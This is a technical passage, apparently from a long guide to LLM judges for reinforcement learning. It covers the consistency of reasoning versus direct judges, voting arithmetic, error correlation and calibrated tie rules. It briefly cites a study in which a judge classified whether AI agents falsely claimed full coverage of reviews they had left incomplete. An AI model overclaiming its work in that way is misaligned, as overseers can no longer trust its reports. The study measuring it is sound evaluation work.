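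Disagreement between traces would cancel the effect if GPT-4o's average score varied from trace to trace with a standard deviation of roughly 0.095, or about three quarters of a point on the nine-point scale. Variances add, so this threshold is √(0.103² - 0.039²). The reasoning judge would be steadier overall than the direct one only if the variation were below the threshold. The published spreads are compatible with variation above or below it.

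### Reading a mean or estimating one

A direct judge's mean verdict takes a single call, because software can calculate it exactly from the token probabilities. There is no such shortcut for a reasoning judge, which might write any of a vast number of traces. The developer has to sample K of them and average the results, which leaves a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q)/K}$$

In the previous section's invented example, the between-trace variance was 0.182, so estimating the mean from one trace gives a standard error of 0.43. Averaging 16 traces reduces it to 0.11, and reaching 0.05 takes 73. At 1,000 tokens per trace, that is 73,000 generated tokens for a single verdict, whereas the direct judge's mean can be computed from the probabilities at one position alone.

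The effect of reasoning on consistency therefore depends on how the software reads the direct judge's verdict. If it reads the probabilities, reasoning can only add sampling variance, so the only reason to use it would be better accuracy. If the provider returns only text and the developer samples it at a temperature above zero, the direct judge is noisy too, and reasoning may make verdicts more or less consistent.

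A mean can be computed exactly and still be poor, as with Prometheus, which got 33.4% in pairwise ranking even though the software read its probabilities exactly. Wang, Zhang and Choi's comparison was somewhat unfair to reasoning, because the direct judges used their whole distribution of verdicts while the reasoning judges had one trace each. Voting over several traces would restore some of the lost spread, so the 30 wins out of 40 don't apply to a reasoning judge that votes.

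### Turning reasoning on and off

A direct test of consistency would give one judge the same items in the same order many times with reasoning and many times without. None of the studies discussed here does this. The two that come closest switch reasoning on and off in the same judge, but they change something in the input between calls.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested the three smallest Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a "thinking" phase. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 77.1% to 96.1% in the reasoning category (mathematics and coding problems) and from 60.1% to 78.8% on hard chat comparisons, but by only one percentage point in ordinary chat. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on both hard chat and safety even with thinking.

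These results are more favorable to reasoning than Wang, Zhang and Choi's, possibly because Qwen3's developers had trained it to produce long reasoning, whereas the earlier judges wrote a brief explanation on request. The format may also have contributed, since Jayarao and colleagues compared pairs of answers, and reasoning usually helped with pairs in the earlier experiment.

A consistency test on 1,000 RewardBench items measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after a change that should not affect it. The changes included swapping the order of the answers and inserting a sentence, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of them. Averaged over the categories, thinking raised consistency under every change. For example, consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3% for the swap and from 86.6% to 91.8% for the popularity claim.

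This is mainly a measure of resistance to bias, but each verdict was also a single sample at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, so some of the verdicts would have changed on an identical rerun. One of their conditions comes fairly close to such a rerun. They added an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants volunteering at an animal shelter, which should have little influence on a judge. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same, next to the results for swapping the order:

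| Change between the two calls | Thinking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | Off | 95.3 | 72.8 | 88.9 | 76.4 |
| Order swapped | On | 95.3 | 80.0 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Off | 94.7 | 84.1 | 93.6 | 84.4 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | On | 95.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 |

When the irrelevant sentence was added, the share of changed verdicts in the reasoning category was 15.6% without thinking and 3.4% with it. In chat and safety, the share was nearly the same in both modes. This is what the convergence mechanism predicts, since a judge can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but often can't do the same for a chat reply. The evidence is indirect, and the sentence itself may have influenced some verdicts. The sampling settings also differed slightly between the two modes.

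The gain in consistency in the reasoning category also comes partly from the gain in accuracy. If a judge is right 96% of the time in each of two calls, the calls can disagree on at most 8% of the items, compared with up to 46% at 77% accuracy. Anything that makes a judge accurate enough will therefore also make it consistent on items with a clear right answer. This doesn't apply to close cases, and rollouts to the same prompt are often close in quality.

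Feng and colleagues tested judges on close cases. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, and had judges compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, making them similar to a group of rollouts from one model. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave incompatible verdicts in the two orders on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones.

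Feng and colleagues' standard prompt asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When they asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent on both versions. The results varied much more on the hard version, where Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent but DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. They describe this as a difference between weaker and top-tier models, but that explanation doesn't fit their own figures very well. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3 had 46.7% incompatible verdicts on hard pairs, compared with 41.3% for Qwen3-30B, so it may have had less consistency to lose.

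Their measure mixes position bias with sampling noise. Let a be the probability that the judge prefers a given answer when that answer comes first, and b the probability that it prefers the same answer when it comes second. Leaving ties aside, the probability of incompatible verdicts is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b = a(1-a) + b(1-b) + (a-b)^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the sampling variances in the two orders, and the last comes from position bias. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the judge gives incompatible verdicts half the time. Sampling contributes 0.09 and 0.25 to that total, and bias contributes 0.16. If reasoning lowers the total, it may have lowered any of the three terms. Repeated calls in each order would make it possible to estimate each term separately.

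Some of their other data suggests that position bias caused much of the inconsistency for at least one judge. They ran the whole test ten times with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the average inconsistency had a variance of only 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ across runs. Sampling noise alone would have produced a variance at least three times as large on the easy pairs and nine times as large on the hard ones. (Without position bias or ties, a pair is inconsistent with probability at most one half, which sets a minimum for how much the average must vary between runs.) The same pairs were therefore probably failing in run after run. Reasoning may mostly make judges more resistant to position bias, with little effect on repeatability.

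More written discussion can make verdicts less consistent. In the same study, a debate between several copies of the 4-billion-parameter model, each playing a different role, raised the share of incompatible verdicts on easy pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%.

### More or less reasoning effort

Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Comparing two settings can show whether more reasoning matters, although it is not the same as turning reasoning off.

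When Feng and colleagues raised the effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to medium and high, its verdicts became more consistent across orders, though they call the overall gain from deeper reasoning minor. Two studies from 2026 found even less:

- Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran ten reasoning models at low and medium effort. The judges received 600 difficult exam questions, each with a model's answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points between the two settings, and 2.0% of verdicts changed.
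- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive judges apply rubrics to essays, dialogues and other texts, 5,003 judgments in all for each judge. High effort changed individual figures but none of the main conclusions about accuracy, cost or shared errors.

The task in the first study needed relatively little reasoning, because the judge could compare the answer with the correct one. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 items. Only 47 items were ambiguous, meaning fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed. The change in effort altered 13.5% of verdicts on these items, which by my arithmetic accounted for about half of all the changes.

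Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that the changes were not statistically significant, but the verdicts may still have been unstable. With two conditions, their test compares the number of verdicts that went from "correct" to "incorrect" with the number that went the other way, so it would find no effect if 50 verdicts changed in each direction. We also can't tell how many changes effort caused, because identical reruns would have changed some verdicts too, and the main analysis doesn't include such reruns as a baseline.

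Very low reasoning effort can also leave a judge's output without a usable verdict. In the early experiment where this happened to about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs, Ayyagari had set the thinking budget to 128 tokens, the minimum. He attributes the failures to the judge repeating the same text until it reached the length limit, and thinks a normal budget would probably have prevented them.

Even when reasoning has little effect on consistency, it could still correct systematic errors. Rao and Callison-Burch give some reason to doubt this for rubric judgments. They compared their reasoning judges with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, much like a direct judge. On the errors Jev made with the most confidence, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.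 This suggests that judges often make the same mistakes with or without written reasoning, although the comparison did not test the same model both ways, and some of the shared "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters.

### Reruns of judges that reason

Rerunning a judge on identical input measures its repeatability directly. The available rerun experiments don't include a comparison without reasoning, so they show how consistent a reasoning judge can be but not whether reasoning makes it more consistent.

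In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each case eight times with identical input. The verdict was unanimous in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In 43 of the 69 cases without a unanimous verdict, the calls disagreed about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap. That distinction is a matter of interpretation, and the judge can reasonably emphasize different phrases in different reasoning traces.

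In Ayyagari's reruns at temperature zero, disagreement was similarly concentrated in a small set of items. His main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote an explanation before each verdict. All ten verdicts matched on about seven items in eight. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which is what a split of seven to three or eight to two would produce. Even with the explanations, then, verdicts on these items varied substantially from run to run, and such items would probably be more common in a group of similar rollouts.

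Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were more consistent than Llama 3.1 on two benchmarks, but they differ from Llama in much more than their reasoning. On one criterion, the fluency of summaries, Llama was instead the most consistent of the three. Fluency is arguably a matter of taste, so diverging reasoning traces may explain this result, but a single criterion on which all the judges had low consistency isn't enough to establish that.

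Resistance to bias isn't a substitute for repeatability in any of these comparisons. The contrast that *Reliability without Validity* found between Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench is even larger on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The two models were equally repeatable on JudgeBench, but swapping the order of the answers changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and only 2.0% of Gemini's.

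### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Different traces can also end in the same verdict but contain incompatible reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check 320 performance reviews and career statements that language models had written from synthetic employee profiles. The judges answered yes/no questions, such as whether a text stayed within a word limit, and wrote a justification before each answer. Each judge ran 90 times on every text at temperature zero.

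On average, more than 99% of the runs agreed on the verdict. To measure the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or main assertion from each justification, grouped those with nearly the same meaning, and calculated what share of the runs fell into the largest group:

| Question | Stability of the reasons |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19.4% |
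| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35.2% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76.0% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83.3% |
| Does the review mention at least two project examples? | 95.9% |

Both results can be true, as the word count shows. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, but both counts are under 200, so the verdict is "Yes" each time. In the variance decomposition, the traces differ but q is the same after all of them, so the between-trace variance is zero.

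The stability measure is so strict that it counts 155 and 156 words as different reasons, and a low value doesn't always indicate bad reasoning. A judge that calls a career statement action-oriented because of the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another may be right both times. But when a judge gives different word counts for the same statement, at most one can be correct. Shergadwala concludes that the judges invent evidence to justify a verdict they already favour. This is possible, but judges that miscount the words and then compare the total with the limit would produce the same data.

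Another reason the verdicts agreed almost perfectly is that most texts passed most checks, so a judge that always answered "Yes" would have looked excellent. On one question about headlines, 99.8% of verdicts agreed, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was only 0.52.

In reinforcement learning, rollouts may not stay so far from the limits. If longer answers earn more reward, training will tend to push answers towards the 200-word limit, and a judge whose count varies by seven words would pass a 198-word answer in one call and fail it in the next. Testing the judge only on shorter answers would not reveal this problem. Shergadwala recommends using code for word counts, format checks and exact matches, and using the judge only for checks that code can't do.

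## Sampling several critiques and combining their verdicts

When a judge's reasoning traces lead to different verdicts, a developer can sample several traces and combine their verdicts. Voting reduces the noise if the samples are independent. How much accuracy it adds depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes and on the rule for combining the votes.

### The averaged score in GenRM-CoT

Much of the later work on voting with reasoning judges refers to GenRM-CoT, the generative verifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. To train it, they needed example traces that end in a correct verdict. A program wrote the traces for two string-manipulation tasks, and the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

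Zhang and colleagues generated training data for a verifier by showing Gemini a reference solution with the correct final answer, which made errors easier to locate, and then filtering its traces. Without the reference, keeping the traces that reach the right verdict gives poor data, because a model that guesses "Yes" or "No" is right half the time and its bad reasoning passes the filter. The researchers left the reference out of the training inputs, so the finished verifier works without one.

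GenRM-CoT's score for a solution is the average probability of "Yes" over K sampled traces:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)}, I)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, with K = 32 by default, but it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. The difference matters in best-of-N selection, which requires ranking the candidates. Suppose two wrong solutions have average scores of 0.25 and 0.44. A majority vote over the printed verdicts would usually give "No" for both, whereas averaging preserves the gap between them.

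On GSM8K, best-of-N solved more problems as the number of votes increased, for all three verifier sizes (2 to 9 billion parameters). Two votes were enough to beat a single greedy trace. With 32 votes, the largest verifier raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's solve rate from 73% to 93.4%, although most of this gain comes from having a good verifier choose among many solutions rather than from voting. On college mathematics, a single trace could already beat a classifier.

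With the same number of votes, Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to act as a judge did worse than the fine-tuned verifiers, even though the verifiers were built on less capable models.

Later work treats the number of traces per solution as a choice. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) varies it alongside the number of solutions, and the next section discusses how to divide a budget between the two. *Heimdall* (2025), which also samples repeated verifications, points out that best-of-N can fail even on an easy problem, because the verifier can approve a wrong solution by chance and the system may then select it as the final answer.

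The risk of approving a wrong solution grows with the number of candidates. If a verifier approves each wrong solution with probability 0.1, the chance that it approves at least one of 30 is 96%. Requiring a majority of five votes for each solution reduces this to 23%. *Heimdall* uses a method called pessimistic verification, which pools solutions that reach the same final answer, so a single mistaken approval has less influence. The method can't help much when very few of the sampled solutions are correct. On each of four problems, only one of 256 sampled solutions was correct, and Heimdall found it on one of them.

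### The arithmetic of voting

Let p again be the probability that a judge gives verdict A on an item, and t the correct verdict, with 1 for A and 0 for B. Averaging K independent printed verdicts divides only the noise part of the expected squared error by K:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar V - t)^2] = (p-t)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as K grows, but the first doesn't depend on K. This is the floor that systematic error sets. For a judge with p = 0.7, the squared error develops like this:

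| Verdicts averaged | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.132 | 0.532 |
| 32 | 0.097 | 0.497 |
| No limit | 0.090 | 0.490 |

Voting removes the same amount of noise in both columns. That noise makes up most of the error when A is correct but less than a third of it when B is correct.

A majority vote changes the outcome in a different way. If a single verdict on an item is correct with probability a, and K is odd, the majority is correct with probability

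$$P_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j} a^j (1-a)^{K-j}$$

With five votes and a = 0.7, the chance of exactly three correct votes is 0.309, of four 0.360 and of five 0.168. The total is 0.837, so the judge goes from 70% to about 84%. The same formula makes a judge that is right 45% of the time worse:

| Votes | Right 70% of the time per call | Right 45% of the time per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
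| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 38% |
| 15 | 95% | 35% |

A majority vote moves the result towards whichever verdict the judge gives most often, and that verdict may be wrong. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a general version for any number of possible answers. If the correct answer $y_1$ is also the most probable one, then with N samples

$$\Pr(\text{majority picks } y_1) \ge 1 - \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

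where $p_k$ is the probability of answer k. If some wrong answer is more probable than $y_1$, a matching bound shows that the chance of getting $y_1$ falls exponentially instead.

How fast the majority settles depends on the gap between the probabilities, so close items need more votes. With p = 0.7, 15 votes are enough for the majority to match the judge's more common verdict 95% of the time. With p = 0.55, it takes about 270. This fits Yagubyan's finding that a majority needed more trials to settle on high-variance questions than on the average question.

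### When the votes repeat the same mistake

A judge's 70% accuracy can refer to its repeated verdicts on one item or to its average over a benchmark. The formula for majority votes holds only for a single item. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on half of the items and 45% of the time on the other half, which averages to 70%. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.9% and lowers it on the hard half to 41%. The new average is 70.3%, whereas putting the benchmark accuracy into the formula would predict 84%.

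Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how far real judges depart from the simple formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They sampled the same judge several times at temperature 0.7 and compared the accuracy of the majority vote with two predictions. One treated all votes as independent, with the same accuracy on every item. The other used the correlation ρ between the errors of two calls on the same item. ρ is 0 when a mistake in one call doesn't make a mistake in the next any more likely, and 1 when the calls on each item are either all right or all wrong.

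To turn ρ into a prediction, they assume that the judge's accuracy varies from item to item according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

$$a \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. Averaging $P_K$ over this distribution gives the predicted accuracy of the vote. For a judge with an average accuracy of 70%, five votes give 84% if ρ is 0, about 74% if ρ is 0.3, and 71% if ρ is 0.7.

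The measured correlations were high. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.664 and 0.706 for judges from the MiniMax family. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, a total gain of eight pairs. The independence formula was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar, and the corrected formula by 0.8.

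A high ρ is partly good because it means the judge is repeatable. At ρ = 0.95 and an average accuracy near one half, two calls disagree on only about 2.5% of items, so nearly all of the judge's errors are systematic and voting can remove very little noise. A judge whose traces diverge more would have a lower ρ and gain more from voting. A developer can estimate ρ from a few calls on each of a set of labelled items before collecting more votes.

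Another way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes, K/(1 + (K-1)ρ). With ρ = 0.7, this number stays below 1/0.7, or about 1.4, no matter how many times the developer calls the judge. Using different judges lowers the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten different judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

The same floor also appears when comparing whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) counted how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the direction of human preferences on 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Individual human votes were noisier, and eight pairs required 50 or more. But Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce the human direction on eight pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed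 on 16. On those pairs, the judge either favoured the other system or gave verdicts too close to an even split, so a developer who looked only at noise could easily have chosen the wrong judge.

### Summed scores and filtered critiques in DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed a reward model specifically to benefit from repeated sampling. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, which they built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, handles general requests as well as problems with a checkable answer. It scores a set of answers as follows:

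1. Software shuffles the answers, so that no answer always comes first.
2. The judge writes a set of principles, which are criteria suited to the particular request, such as factual accuracy or clarity.
3. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
4. The system repeats this k times and adds up the scores for each answer.

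The judge writes new principles for each sample, so the samples can differ in their criteria as well as in how they apply them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger set of principles more accurately reflects the range of relevant considerations. Summing the scores also distinguishes between answers more finely than a single score does. Two good answers may both get an 8 in one sample, but totals over 32 samples can range from 32 to 320, so exact ties become rare.

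The shuffling also lets voting reduce position bias. If each answer appears in each position about equally often, much of the advantage of coming first cancels out in the total.

Some critiques will still be bad, and adding up the scores gives them the same weight as the good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to recognize the bad ones. This classifier reads a set of principles with its critique and estimates whether the resulting scores are correct. For training, they counted a sample as correct if the best answer had received the highest score. At run time, the system ranks the k samples by the classifier's output, discards the lower half and adds up the scores from the rest.

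The table shows the judge's accuracy in percent on four benchmarks. The sampled traces used a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | One greedy trace | One sampled trace | 32 samples, summed | 32 samples, better half summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 69.0 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
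| Average | 69.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that summing 32 samples gains 3.1 points over one sampled trace. But a developer who can run only one trace would use greedy decoding, and the gain over that is only 1.1 points. The other 2.0 points make up for accuracy lost by sampling. Returns also diminish quickly, since eight samples already reach an average of 70.6. The meta reward model adds another 1.8 points at 32 samples, which is more than voting gains over greedy decoding.

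On RewardBench, summing the scores from 32 samples matched a single greedy trace from a 671-billion-parameter version of the judge, which scored 88.4. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because the larger judge had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage.

PPE Correctness shows most clearly that sampling more critiques can leave most of a judge's errors in place. The benchmark consists of pairs of answers to questions with a verifiable solution, so guessing would score about 50%. Going from one sampled trace to 32 raised accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.4%. When Liu and colleagues instead gave the judge the correct answer as a reference, a single greedy trace reached 91.6%. On the benchmark's programming problems, the judge did no better than guessing without a reference, scoring 50.1% with a greedy trace and 49.9% with 32 samples. With a reference it scored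 86.6%, so the judge had lacked the correct answer, which sampling more critiques couldn't supply.

The meta reward model can get below this floor because its training gives it information that the votes don't contain. However, its benefit on PPE Correctness was very uneven. At 32 samples, the filter raised accuracy on the instruction-following questions from 61.0% to 70.4%, about two thirds of its total gain on the benchmark. It added less than one point on the mathematics and programming problems.

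It's not clear how much of the gain comes from recognizing bad critiques. Liu and colleagues also built a conventional scalar reward model on the same base model. It used no critiques and scored 66.7% on PPE Correctness, higher than the filtered judge. Scalar models may be better at this benchmark, in which case adding a scalar component would help even if it didn't recognize bad critiques. The scalar model was much worse on RMB, at 57.9%, so replacing the judge with it would not have been an improvement overall.

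The best number of samples to keep also depends on the task. Keeping only the sample that the meta reward model ranked highest gave 65.2% on PPE Correctness, better than keeping half. But it lowered accuracy on RMB from 70.3% to 65.2%, losing the benefit of voting there. On average, keeping 8 of 32 samples was nearly as good as keeping 16.

### Ties and narrow majorities

Summed scores seldom tie exactly, so a small difference in the totals can decide the winner. Majority voting has a related problem when the judge chooses between A, B and a tie, because it treats a nine-to-zero vote the same as a five-to-four vote. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that uses the full count of votes.

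Letting the judge declare a tie was justified, because forcing it to choose turned a lack of preference into a position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 336 pairs of translations that human raters considered equal, seeing each pair in both orders. When it had to choose, it picked the translation shown first 385 times and the one shown second 287 times. When it could declare a tie, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and called 253 ties.

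Tie votes are unstable, however. Across three wordings of the same instructions, Gemini's tie rate on these pairs ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. A rule that takes tie votes at face value will therefore give different results for different prompts. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead learn from a small set of labelled examples what a particular pattern of votes means. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample n traces, half of them with A first and half with B first.
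2. Count the votes for A ($c_+$), for B ($c_-$) and for a tie ($c_0$).
3. Compute two features from the counts, one for the margin between A and B and one for the share of ties:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

4. Convert the features into probabilities for the three possible labels:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad p(B) = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\eta_0 + \gamma t}}{Z}$$

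5. Choose the verdict with the lowest expected error, where reversing a preference counts as an error of 2 and confusing a tie with a win counts as 1.

Adding 1 to the counts in step 3 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. In step 4, Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from the Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons that can end in a tie. The parameter β controls how much the margin matters, $\eta_0$ controls how common ties are in general, and γ controls how much weight the tie votes get.

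The last step names a winner only if that label's probability is greater than one half, and otherwise returns a tie. Choosing A has an expected error of 2p(B) + p(tie), and choosing a tie has an expected error of p(A) + p(B). The first is smaller exactly when p(A) is greater than one half, and the same holds for B.

Dadkhahi and colleagues fit the three parameters on 5% of each dataset, about 50 pairs for most tasks. They minimize a smooth measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true labels rather than the final error, because the final error stays constant under small changes in the parameters and then jumps when a verdict changes.

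For example, take β = 1.2, $\eta_0$ = log 8 and γ = 0.5, which are typical of the values fitted for a task on following precise instructions. Nine traces with no tie votes then give:

| Votes for A and B | Margin s | p(A) | p(tie) | p(B) | Majority vote | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.04 | A | A |
| 5 to 4 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.20 | A | Tie |

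With these parameters, the calibrated rule returns a tie even when the vote is eight to one, because p(A) is 0.46. Half of the pairs in this task are ties, so the rule requires strong evidence to pick a winner.

The tests covered two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. The main metric was the mean absolute error, which averages the errors of 0, 1 and 2 defined in step 5. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Factuality task:

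| Rule | Error, 4 samples | Error, 12 samples | Accuracy, 4 samples | Accuracy, 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.615 | 0.647 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Calibrated rule | 0.487 | 0.451 | 53.6% | 56.6% |

Majority voting got worse with more samples on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. Adding votes has this effect when the judge's most common verdict is wrong. On Factuality, 53.3% of the pairs are ties, but the majority vote returned a tie on only about 6% of them. On most true ties, the judge tended to prefer one answer, and extra samples only made that preference more certain to win the vote. With four samples, chance probably produced more even splits, some of which happened to be correct. The calibrated rule, by contrast, improved with more samples on every task.

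The gain on Factuality is less impressive than it looks in the table. Always returning "tie" would give an accuracy of 53.3% and an error of about 0.467, which is slightly lower than the calibrated rule's error with four samples and not much higher than its error with twelve. Most of the improvement over majority voting on this task therefore comes from learning that ties are common. The votes contributed much more on the other tasks. For mathematics, always returning "tie" would give an error of about 0.50, compared with 0.285 for the calibrated rule with twelve samples.

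A breakdown of the Factuality results shows what the rule gives up:

| | Majority vote | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|
| True ties recognized | 8% | 75% |
| True winners recognized | 81% | 34% |
| True winners called a tie | 4% | 63% |
| Preferences reversed | 15% | 3% |

If a developer mainly wants to avoid rewarding the worse answer, the calibrated rule is far better. But it results in a tie for most pairs in which one answer is better, so someone who needs to identify the better answer would lose a lot of information. The metric favours caution because it counts a reversal as twice as bad as a missed preference.

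The labels also favour the calibrated rule. Dadkhahi and colleagues created the ties by pairing two acceptable answers or two unacceptable ones. One unacceptable answer can be worse than another, so a judge that prefers one may be right, but the benchmark counts that preference as an error.

Majority voting can also make the opposite error and return too many ties. On Chinese-to-English translation, where the instructions made "same" the default rating, it returned a tie on about 49% of pairs when the true share was 18%. The calibrated rule reduced this to about 33%. With two samples, the calibrated judge beat four of the eight human raters on this task, and with 12 samples it beat seven. Each rater was measured against the consensus of the other raters.

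Calibration needs few labels. On the two tasks where Dadkhahi and colleagues give the comparison, 20 labelled examples were enough to beat majority voting by a wide margin, and the benefit levelled off between 60 and 100 examples. The fitted parameters transferred well among most of the RewardBench 2 tasks, but those fitted on Factuality didn't, and transfer between translation and RewardBench 2 was usually poor. Changing the judge or prompt also changes the tie rate, so the developer should refit the parameters after either change.

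The method also needs traces that differ. With 12 samples, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the error on Factuality from 0.451 to 0.466, and most of the other tasks showed a similar loss at some sample size. At a low temperature, the votes tend to repeat one another and contain less information about how close the case is.

The experiments didn't compare against a majority vote with a required margin, such as one that calls a tie unless one side leads by at least six votes. A developer could tune that margin on the same labelled examples. So it's unclear how much of the benefit requires the Davidson model, and how much would come from any rule that used labels to decide when a lead is large enough.

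### Choosing a rule

A majority vote is enough when the verdict is a category and only the winning category matters, as when a system accepts or rejects a solution. It requires only the printed verdicts. With two categories, an odd number of votes avoids ties.

If the system has to rank answers or use the size of the reward, averaging the verdicts is better than taking a majority vote. An average preserves the difference between a solution that 60% of traces approve and one that 90% approve, while a majority vote over many traces would approve both. Averaging token probabilities, where they are available, also makes sense, for the same reason that the mean of a direct judge's distribution usually works better than its mode. When Liu and colleagues tested a pairwise judge with eight samples, counting votes raised its average accuracy from 67.0% to 67.6%, and weighting the votes by token probability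 raised it to 68.1%.

Averaging numerical scores also has a weakness, because a trace with extreme scores counts for more. Suppose two traces give answer A a 7 and answer B a 6, and a third gives A a 3 and B an 8. Two of the three traces score A higher, but B wins by 20 points to 17. This result is right if the third trace identifies a serious error that the others miss, and wrong if its scores are based on a misreading of the answer.

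A filter is meant for this situation because it can examine the critique instead of only counting its verdict. It requires labelled data and a second model, which also misses some kinds of error. The filter is worth having if the judge's good and bad critiques can be told apart, but the uneven results on PPE Correctness show that they sometimes can't.

A calibrated rule is the best choice when ties are common and a false preference does more harm than a missed one. It needs perhaps 50 to 100 labelled examples from the same task, judged by the same model with the same prompt.

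Since the best rule depends on the judge and the task, it's worth testing several on the same votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small trusted set to choose between majority voting and more specialized filters, to avoid applying a filter that doesn't suit a new setting. The test takes little extra compute because the developer can sample the traces once and apply every rule to them. It should include a single greedy trace as a baseline and, for tasks with ties, a program that always returns the most common label. If neither a majority nor an average beats the greedy trace, the judge's remaining errors are probably systematic, and a reference answer or a different judge is likely to help more than further samples.

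## Longer reasoning or more samples on a fixed budget

Voting leaves a judge's systematic errors in place, but longer reasoning may correct some of them. With a budget of B tokens per verdict, a developer can sample K = B/L traces of L tokens each, so longer traces mean fewer votes.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and the developer averages K scores. The expected squared error again has a systematic part and a noise part, but both now depend on L:

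$$E = b(L)^2 + \frac{v(L)}{K} = b(L)^2 + \frac{v(L)\,L}{B}$$

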